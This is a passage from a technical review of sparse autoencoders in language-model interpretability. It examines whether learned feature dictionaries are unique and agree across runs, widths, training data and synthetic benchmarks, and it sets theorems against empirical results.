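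The round trip must work for every $k$-sparse code, including combinations of features that never occur in text. Perfect reconstruction of the training data doesn't guarantee this. For example, with the atoms $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, an encoder can reconstruct the activation $(1,1)$ exactly using the second atom alone. But the code that uses the first and third atoms gives the same activation, so a round trip that starts from that code returns a different one.

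Song and colleagues therefore also require the training data to include, for every possible $k$-sparse code, an activation that produces it. No finite dataset can meet this condition, because feature strengths vary continuously and so there are infinitely many such codes.

Even unlimited data wouldn't help. The encoder in their proof computes the inner product of $x$ with each atom and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value. When only latents $i$ and $j$ are active, the round trip requires

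$$a_i^\top(z_ia_i+z_ja_j)=z_i$$

for all strengths $z_i$ and $z_j$, which is possible only if $a_i$ has length one and is perpendicular to $a_j$. For $k \ge 2$ this applies to every pair of atoms, so there can be at most $d$ of them. Separate encoder weights don't remove the problem, because O'Neill and colleagues proved that no one-step encoder can recover every code when $m > d$ and $k \ge 2$. The guarantee therefore never covers an overcomplete TopK SAE with more than one active latent.

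TopK SAEs can find the right atoms in a small synthetic problem. On data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs matched the true atoms with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. But TopK runs agreed poorly with one another on Nelson and colleagues' much larger problem.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Model and number of latents | Measure | Agreement |
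|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 | Encoder direction and atom both match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Encoder direction and atom both match | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average cosine of matched atoms | 0.80 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Atom recurs in both other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Atom recurs | Under 10% |
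| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Encoder direction and atom both match | Under 2% |

Differences in the measure explain only part of the spread. Lim and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook both trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and used a threshold of 0.7 to decide whether an atom recurred, yet one found that 64% did and the other under 10%. The second study's dictionary was twice as wide, and the training recipes differed. A single percentage therefore reflects how the SAE was trained at least as much as it reflects the model.

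Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained SAEs on the same model overlapped less as they added latents. One likely reason is that wider SAEs have more latents for rare features, and these latents receive less training. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. The pattern was less regular in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, where some latents without counterparts fired quite often.

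Allowing more active latents also reduces agreement. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, the share of latents that recurred was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. Many latents at $k = 256$ never fired, but only about 16% of those that did fire recurred. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting $k$ too low mixes features together in every latent. Separate runs could agree on the same mixtures, so agreement is a risky guide for choosing $k$.

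Studies disagree on whether separately trained SAEs overlap more when they use ReLU or TopK. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, and Fel and colleagues found the same on DINOv2, with average cosines of 0.71 for ReLU and 0.54 for TopK. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, but many latents in their ReLU SAEs rarely fired, which lowered the ReLU average.

Poor separation between atoms doesn't seem to be the main cause of disagreement. Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours recurred most, and that crowding around an atom was the best single predictor of whether it would recur. They had expected isolated atoms to recur most, and theorems based on coherence also favour well-separated atoms. One explanation they suggest is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent.

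Most of these runs were also not fully independent. Paulo and Belrose, like Lim and colleagues, trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, which may make the dictionaries easier to match. Starting from the same seed can have a stronger effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may overstate agreement.

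### More training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how much data SAEs need by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. The smaller runs soon reconstructed activations almost as well as the largest run, but their individual features took much longer to match. The table gives the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents rather than the number for each input.

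| Activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings already gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but the directions were still far apart.

These figures measure how close a small run comes to one particular large run, not how well runs with different seeds agree. The runs may even have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents had the same index in their SAEs (2782, for example), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated.

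It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the data itself. Ghosh and colleagues report that they fixed the batch size and the number of training steps and used each activation once, but these can't all be true when the amount of data varies a hundredfold. The smaller runs may have had fewer updates.

Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between seeds increases with training time. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as clearly stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs converge to the same features as the amount of data grows, but they assume that all the best solutions share those features. If different dictionaries fit equally well, more data doesn't determine which one a run learns.

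### Making runs agree

Researchers can raise agreement between dictionaries by restricting which ones training can return, but this doesn't necessarily bring the dictionaries closer to the true features. For example, an SAE whose atoms had to be the coordinate axes and their opposites would return the same dictionary every time, whatever the true features were.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the strictly shared portion of live latents from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the latents died. The number of shared latents at $k = 40$ therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit came from using a smaller dictionary.

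Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced, build each atom from the data. The method first summarises the activations by 32,000 cluster centres $c_i$, and then learns weights for averaging them:

$$\hat a_j=\sum_i w_{ji}c_i+\lambda_j,\qquad w_{ji}\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_{ji}=1$$

The strict version sets $\lambda_j = 0$, and the relaxed version allows a small correction. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average cosine between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction. It also improved recovery, raising accuracy on the collages from 81% to 94%.

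Some of the gain in agreement may have other causes. In Fel and colleagues' published code, the atoms start at the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres also share a starting dictionary. The atoms are also more alike in general. Based on the reported ranks, about 17% of their total squared length lies along a single direction, compared with under 1% for the TopK SAE. This shared direction raises the cosine similarity even between unrelated atoms.

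The restriction can also exclude the true atoms. In the earlier example, the atoms were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and both strengths lay between 1 and 2. Any weighted average of such activations also has both coordinates between 1 and 2, so it can't point along either true atom. Strict archetypal SAEs could all learn the same rival atoms, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and still reconstruct perfectly.

Wang and colleagues instead extend the Matryoshka idea with ordered SAEs. The first latent must reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself, then the first two together, and so on, with a weight $p_\ell$ for each stage:

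$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}p_\ell\,\Big\|x-\sum_{j\le\ell}\hat z_j\hat a_j\Big\|^2$$

They state a theorem that when $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$ and codes are non-negative, minimising this loss returns the true atoms in order of how often they are active. The theorem is false as stated. In one counterexample, two atoms have a cosine of 0.6, and each input contains exactly one of them at strength 1, equally often. With $p_1 = 0.7$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, the true dictionary has a loss of $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, because the first latent alone misses half the inputs. If the first latent represents every input instead, it leaves an error of 0.64 on half of them at both stages, for a loss of 0.32. This is the same pressure that causes hedging in Matryoshka SAEs.

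On the synthetic data with 100 atoms, ordered SAEs raised the average cosine with the true atoms from 0.48 to 0.81 and agreement between runs from 0.57 to 0.66. The test suited the method because some features were much more common than others. On Gemma 2 2B, the earliest latents of ordered SAEs agreed better between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen groups, but agreement over all 4,096 latents was lower.

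On Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs trained on different text collections agreed closely when they started from the same weights, with an average cosine of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later latents had barely moved from their starting positions. They say the ordered loss "effectively selects a canonical basis", but warn that imposing the wrong order could suppress other equally valid bases.

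## Whether dictionaries of different sizes share one set of features

Most uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries with the same number of atoms, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Researchers train SAEs of many widths, and a unique dictionary at each width would be of little use if those dictionaries were inconsistent with each other.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't break down into smaller parts). They argue that SAEs don't find such a set at any width. Peng and colleagues argue that a canonical set exists and that SAEs recover more of it as they get wider.

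### Stitching two dictionaries together

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so we can move latents between SAEs and see what happens to the error. Leask and colleagues call this stitching:

1. Add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one.
2. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. They call it a novel latent.
3. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the sum now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and swap it for the similar latents in the smaller SAE instead of adding it.

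Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity with any atom in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2 Small, latents below 0.7 tended to lower the error and those above tended to raise it. In Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was about 0.4.

The GPT-2 SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE. Adding these novel latents to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues moved in steps from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the rest with their counterparts. A workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, reports the same two kinds of latent in Pythia-410M.

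The small SAEs were therefore incomplete, and even the largest may have been, since going from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still lowered the squared error from 1.21 to 1.14. This is consistent with a single underlying set of features, because a small SAE could contain part of that set and a larger SAE more of it. The other 879 latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had counterparts in the smaller one.

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which is harder to reconcile with a canonical set of features. These latents appeared to be combinations of the smaller SAE's latents, like the "red triangle" latent that a penalty on total activation strength encourages.

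### Taking "Einstein" apart

To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the atoms of another SAE. It approximates each atom as a sum of a few "meta-latents". A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, using an average of four per atom, explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE.

The latent for "Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The latent for "Android" broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The four wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general topic was often enough to pick the right one.

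The 55% is well above chance. In 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random atom. But atoms can share structure without being combinations. Suppose every scientist has an atom of the form

$$a_i=\sqrt{0.55}\,v+\sqrt{0.45}\,r_i$$

where $v$ is a direction common to scientists and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. A single meta-latent along $v$ would explain 55% of each atom. But only $r_i$ distinguishes Einstein from Bohr, and no meta-latent contains it. By contrast, "blue" and "square" would fully explain a true "blue square" combination. The meta-SAE result therefore doesn't separate combinations from atoms that merely point in related directions.

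The meta-latent for words starting with E is better evidence of a combination. The latent for "Einstein" may have absorbed part of the direction for E, as the latent for "short" absorbed part of the direction for S.

A latent from a narrow SAE can also be decomposed into latents from a wider one. Peng and colleagues took a latent for "transform" from an SAE with 4,096 latents and approximated its atom using 17 atoms from an SAE with 131,072, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.975. The largest contributions came from atoms for the word itself, the Transformers franchise, change in general, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the wide SAE's latents as the parts, whereas Leask and colleagues treat the narrow SAE's latents as the parts. Linear algebra alone doesn't determine which latents are the parts, because $c = a + b$ can be rearranged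 as $a = c - b$.

How far atoms decompose also depends on how the SAE is trained. Bussmann and colleagues fitted meta-SAEs to their widest SAEs, and these explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK SAEs but 42% for Matryoshka SAEs. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE together with a meta-SAE and penalises atoms that the meta-SAE can reconstruct. At least some of the composition therefore comes from the SAE rather than the network.

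Leask and colleagues' SAEs may also have been too sparse. The average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 as the width grew 128-fold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that SAEs with so few active latents can mix features together. The meta-SAE result is good evidence that these wide SAEs were not atomic, but weaker evidence that no atomic set exists.

### A uniqueness theorem for unknown size

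Peng and colleagues start from a postulate. Every activation is $x = Az$, where the $m$ atoms have length one and at most $k$ strengths are nonzero, all of them non-negative. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower half of restricted isometry,

$$\|Av\|\ge\gamma\|v\|\quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries,}$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, so its spark exceeds $2k$.

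Their first theorem assumes rich supports in a strong sense. Every set of $k$ atoms must occur, and the codes for each set must not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Now take a rival dictionary with $m'$ atoms and at most $k'$ active, which also represents every activation exactly and satisfies the isometry condition for its own $k'$. Then:

- If $m' = m$ and $k' = k$, the rival is $A$ itself, up to order.
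- The rival can't have $k' < k$, however many atoms it has.
- If $m' < m$, then $k' \ge 2k$.

For example, suppose each activation is a positive multiple of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$, so that $m = 3$ and $k = 1$. A dictionary with two atoms can represent at most two of these directions with one atom each, so it needs two atoms for the third. In the running example, where $m = 4096$ and $k = 40$, removing even one atom means some input needs at least 80 atoms.

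To prove this, Peng and colleagues link each true atom to the rival atoms that represent it. Any $2k$ true atoms are linearly independent, so together they link to at least $2k$ rival atoms. Richness implies that the span of any $k$ true atoms lies within the span of some $k'$ rival atoms, so those $k$ atoms link to at most $k'$ rival atoms. If $k' < 2k$, a new variant of Hall's marriage theorem implies that each true atom can be matched to a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary has at least $m$ atoms.

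A companion theorem covers larger reductions for almost every choice of atoms:

$$k'\ge 1+(d-1)\,\frac{m-m'}{m}$$

With $d = 768$, a dictionary a quarter smaller than the true one would need at least 193 active atoms on some input.

The proof also covers larger rival dictionaries with $k' = k$. These must contain every true atom, and any extra atoms are never active. But allowing one more active atom than necessary breaks uniqueness. We can replace $a_1$ with $a_1 - c\,a_2$, rescaled to length one, and add $c\,z_1$ to the strength of $a_2$. This represents every activation exactly with at most $k + 1$ active atoms. The theorem therefore requires knowing $k$ but not $m$.

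It also doesn't rule out the combinations that worry Leask and colleagues. A dictionary with atoms for "blue", "square" and "blue square" has three linearly dependent atoms, so it fails the isometry condition when two or more atoms can be active at once. If features are either on or off, each combination of features is a single point, and a dictionary with one atom per combination represents the data with $k' = 1$. The richness condition excludes such data because it requires feature strengths to vary freely.

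### Common features first

Real SAEs are probably too small and never reconstruct exactly. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle says that such an SAE should still find the most common atoms. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m')$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the $m'$ most common. A dictionary of size $m'$ with the right $k$, and an error within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers atom $i$ whenever

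$$p_i\ge C\,T(m')$$

For any two atoms, each must sometimes be active without the other, and the probability density of activation strengths must stay within fixed bounds. Larger dictionaries leave a smaller tail, so they recover more atoms and keep the common ones.

The hierarchical version recovers which inputs nested features fire on, but not the features' directions. Each family of a parent and two children needs three latents, so this version replaces $T(m')$ with the tail beyond the $m'/3$ most common families.

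The recovery principle gives a very weak numerical guarantee. If an atom's probability falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only like $\sqrt{m'}$, which is 64 for 4,096 latents before including the constant. The proof's value of $C$ exceeds $10^{3000}$ for $k = 32$.

SAEs of different sizes matched far better in simulations. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. At each smaller SAE width, 94 to 96% of latents had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger SAE.

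### Tests on embedding models

They then tested three predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts. The TopK SAEs had nine widths from 512 to 131,072, with $k$ rising from 32 to 128, and were trained on embeddings of about 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many atoms in a small SAE recur in every larger one. Peng and colleagues matched atoms one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

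| Latents | Gemini, other seed at the same size | Gemini, every larger SAE | Nemotron, every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

For Gemini at 32,768 latents, changing the width reduced agreement only slightly more than changing the seed did. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-latent SAEs with $k = 128$, persistence fell to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron, so some of the agreement depends on the choice of $k$.

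The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share atoms. Between pairs of the five collections, 26 to 59% of atoms matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components. Principal components are a weak baseline because they must be perpendicular and can rotate freely when their variances are similar. Some pairs also shared training text, since one collection included all the others.

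The third prediction concerns parent and child features. In the smallest Gemini SAE, a general latent for words starting with A detected 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the best detector for A found only 24% and 34% of these words, and separate latents covered "ab" and "ap". In the SAE with 131,072 latents, a general latent again detected most of both groups (95% and 93%).

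Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules". A narrow SAE has one latent for the whole family, a medium one has a latent for each parent-child pair, and a wide one can represent the parent and each child separately. However, the dip disappeared when they gave the narrower SAEs the same $k = 128$ as the widest, so the parent's return may be due more to the larger $k$ than to the extra width. This still favours a real parent feature.

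Average detection of word prefixes, places and biological groups was best at the two largest widths. Wider SAEs have more latents to choose from, so some improvement would be likely even without atoms. In the widest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found about 115,000 parent-child pairs of latents, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Their rule allows the parent to be inactive on up to about 30% of the child's inputs, so some pairs could still involve partial absorption.

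### Could something other than atoms persist?

The recovery principle shows that true atoms persist across dictionary sizes, but other structures can pass the same tests. Suppose some activations fill a circle on which no direction is special. If a small SAE covers the circle with four evenly spaced atoms and a larger one uses eight, every atom in the small SAE is within 22.5 degrees of one in the larger SAE, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.92 wherever each set is placed on the circle.

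Comparing activity instead of directions doesn't fully solve this. If a latent that fires on 1% of inputs splits into two equal halves, its activity has a correlation of about 0.705 with each half, so either half would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7 even though the original latent is gone. By this measure, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents counted as persisting at a dictionary size of 4,096.

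Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that rejects a match if either latent has another possible partner. This barely changed the share of latents that matched, which ranged from 25 to 57% across text collections. But those SAEs were all the same width, so the result doesn't show how often latents split as SAEs get wider.

A more direct test would be whether features stop splitting as SAEs get larger. A comment on Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* predicts that a feature with seven mutually exclusive values should split into seven latents and, ideally, stay at seven in larger SAEs. Latents covering a continuous circle have no number at which splitting should stop.

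Broad latents that persist as SAEs get wider are harder to explain by splitting alone. Peng and colleagues found that k-means clusters became steadily smaller as their number grew, whereas wide SAEs kept about as many broad latents as narrow SAEs and added rarer latents. The contrast arises partly because k-means assigns each text to only one cluster, while a text can activate up to 128 latents. Even so, the wide SAEs did not use all their extra latents for narrower features, although they could have.

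### From text embeddings to internal activations

An embedding summarises a finished text, whereas a language model's internal activations change with every token and layer and must carry the information later layers need. The SAEs were also trained on datasets used to fine-tune Nemotron, which may have made its features unusually easy to find. Peng and colleagues propose testing internal activations next.

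*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs whose dictionaries were 8 and 16 times as wide as the activations of a model trained on molecules. In layer 1, over 80% of the smaller SAE's atoms had a counterpart in the larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In layers 3 to 5, only 55 to 65% did, although the average best cosine similarity was still about 0.90. A substantial share of atoms therefore persisted under a stricter threshold than Peng and colleagues used, but the comparison covered only a single doubling in width and a much narrower subject than language.

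*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether latents combine as separate features should. If "shovel" and "yellow" are separate features, the latents active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", with some for "yellow" added. Wide enough SAEs behaved this way on synthetic data. For Gemma 3 270M, Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns and compared the latents active on the noun itself. They found a substantial mismatch. Latents for the noun switched off when adjectives were added, even though the phrase still named the same kind of object.

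Absorption could cause this. The model may also represent the noun differently in its new context, for instance by no longer encoding that it directly follows "a". In that case $x = Az$ could still hold, but with features that don't correspond neatly to the words. Finding stable topic features in an embedding model would not establish whether those contextual features are equally stable.

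## Whether real activations meet the conditions

A uniqueness theorem applies to a language model only if the model's activations satisfy the theorem's conditions. Researchers have measured several of these conditions, mostly by fitting SAEs and examining what the SAEs fail to capture and how often their latents fire.

### What SAEs leave out

The theorems assume that $x = Az$ holds exactly or very nearly. If it did, the error of wider and wider SAEs should approach zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to their errors. For $k = 32$ and $m$ latents, it reduces to

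$$\text{error}\approx 1.49\,m^{-0.163}+0.20$$

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks by about 11% with each doubling of width, but the second never shrinks. At 16 million latents the formula gives 0.30, so two thirds of the error is already this floor. Raising $k$ to 200 would only lower the floor to about 0.17.

The error floor is an extrapolation, and it can't hold at every width, since an SAE with an atom for every direction would have no error. But the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct clearly affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the largest SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

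In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector $x - \hat x$ from the activation $x$. It explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Features that the SAE hasn't learned yet would produce linearly predictable error, because they occupy directions that it ignores. The predictable part shrank in wider SAEs, which fits this explanation. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, however, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across widths at a given sparsity.

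Engels and colleagues propose that an SAE's reconstruction error has three sources: features the SAE has no latent for, a dense part of the activation that no sparse sum can capture, and mistakes in the features the SAE did learn. They attribute the unpredictable part of the error mainly to these mistakes. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are exact sparse sums. Adding noise to these activations mostly raised the estimate of the dense part, while adding it to the SAE's output mostly raised the estimate of its mistakes. The test failed on sums of random directions, so it may depend on structure in the SAE's atoms that true features lack.

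Only the dense part contradicts the premise, and nobody knows how large it is. A stronger encoder with the same atoms reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so the one-step encoder isn't its main cause. Features that fill a circle or a curve could also contribute to the error, since a few atoms can only approximate them.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of $x$ predicts the squared length of $x$ almost perfectly. Perpendicular on-off features would produce this result, because each active feature would add a fixed amount to the squared length. But it is weak evidence for sparse structure, because a dense cloud of activations far from the origin would also produce it.

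### How much error the theorems tolerate

The stability theorems allow some error, but even the most accurate of Nelson and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M had an error nearly 60 times their theorem's limit of 0.0066. Making SAEs wider is unlikely to close that gap by itself. A typical error would still be about 0.44 times the activations' typical distance from their average at the error floor that Gao and colleagues fitted.

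The true dictionary might still satisfy the condition, because part of an SAE's error comes from the SAE itself, but we can't measure how far $x$ is from $Az$ without knowing $A$.

### Directions in use on most tokens

The theorems also assume a limit on how many features are active at once, and most recovery algorithms require each feature to be active rarely. Yet some SAE latents fire on 10 to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates these dense latents. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents didn't have this effect, so the density comes from the activations.

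Some dense latents have recognisable functions, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence, adjusting how confident the model's prediction is, or promoting next words that begin with a certain letter. A model needs such information at almost every token, so we shouldn't expect it to be sparse. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

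The 21 dense latents for letters made up a fifth of the dense latents in the last layer, which implies about 105 in total. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so the average token activates at least ten of them. That is a quarter of the latents that an SAE with $k = 40$ activates per token, although dense latents are less common in earlier layers.

Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Dorrell explains this with a toy model in which the data vary along a single line. Strengths can't be negative, so the SAE needs one latent for each side of the average. Two exactly opposite atoms have a coherence of 1 and a spark of 2, so no guarantee based on either applies. Replacing the pair with one atom whose strength can be positive or negative fixes this, but the new atom is active on most tokens.

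An atom in use on every token, with strengths of either sign, also acts as a parent of every other feature. As with dogs and labradors, sparsity can't determine how much of the parent's direction belongs in each child's. Enough tokens on which the parent's strength is exactly zero would resolve this, as would statistical independence. The dense directions may also be ambiguous among themselves. Sun and colleagues caution that because dense latents so often occur together, they may span the right subspace without matching the true directions in it.

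### Rare features

A theorem can guarantee recovery of a feature only if the data contain enough examples of it. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked the latents of TopK SAEs by how often they fire. Frequency fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between $-1.00$ and $-1.20$, and it fell even faster among the rarest latents.

Suppose that 131,072 features follow this pattern and the most common one is active on half of all tokens. In 500 million tokens, the rarest feature would be active about 1,900 times with an exponent of $-1$ and about 180 times with $-1.2$. In 5 million tokens, those counts would fall to about 19 and 2. If the two rarest features were independent, they would be active on the same token about once in 140 datasets of 500 million tokens with an exponent of $-1$, and less often with $-1.2$.

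A rare feature can still be identifiable if it appears alongside a changing set of common ones, but we would need far more examples to estimate its direction well. This may be one reason Ghosh and colleagues found that features kept moving towards those of their largest run long after the reconstruction error had nearly stopped changing.

These frequencies describe latents, and features that no SAE has learned are missing from the count. The true tail could therefore be longer. Wider SAEs may also be slow to reach it, because they can spend extra latents on covering common curved features more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this by letting frequency fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the error on a feature fall as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta < \alpha$, an SAE with $m$ latents discovers a number of features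 proportional to

$$m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

The measured exponents suggest an $\alpha$ of at most 0.2. Doubling the width would then reveal at least 78% more features, so the predicted delay is mild. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ near zero, doubling would reveal only 41% more.

### Why a learned dictionary can't show separation

It is harder to test whether the true atoms are well separated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, because their internal structure is complicated and their features are correlated. It offers no measurement, and measuring the coherence of an SAE's atoms would not settle the question, because those atoms are only estimates of the true ones.

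The estimate can be wrong in either direction. Absorption makes the learned atoms for "dog" and "labrador" overlap even if the true ones are perpendicular. Conversely, Nelson and colleagues' isometry penalty made the atoms of SAEs on Pythia-160M better separated without changing the model itself.

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound rules out the coherence guarantee at $k = 40$ whatever the true atoms are, but the spark and restricted isometry conditions could still hold.

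Another approach is to change the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes recent work on fine-tuning a language model around a fixed SAE so that the model's activations become sparse sums of well-separated atoms. Each activation then has a unique code, but the result applies only to the altered model.

### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can test whether an SAE recovers the true features by generating data from features they have chosen. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. The atoms were active independently of one another, with 20 active on average. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data with the correct width and sparsity.

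When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents for every input.

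They then varied the features' frequencies by a factor of about 20,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, also uses a heavy-tailed distribution by default and notes that very rare features are difficult to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on it, TopK again came closest to the true features. Its average best cosine similarity was 0.64 with $k = 20$ and 0.83 with $k = 100$, while the other three scored between 0.31 and 0.50.

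In the main test, which uses synthetic data, $k\log(m/k)$ is about 100, as large as the number of dimensions, so restricted isometry may fail. In the Pythia-160M example, $k\log(m/k)$ is about a quarter of the number of dimensions. But codes with up to 50 active features are still unique in the synthetic data, because random atoms in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, and TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that recovery was possible in that setting.

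### Controls with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores could reveal a failure on real activations. They trained SAEs while keeping some directions at or near their random starting values. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents on average. The probing score is the accuracy of detecting a concept with a single latent, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures how well changing latents alters one fact without affecting others.

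| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Keeping the atoms near their random start also barely reduced interpretability, from 0.90 to 0.88. The abstract's claim that the controls "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across layers and models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better in only 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

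The control with nearly random atoms can also learn a good deal about the true features. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. By chance, the closest of the SAE's 73,728 atoms would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. Raising the required cosine with the starting direction to 0.95 allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68. Good scores on these tests therefore don't establish that an SAE has found the true atoms, so they can't show that the conditions for finding them hold.

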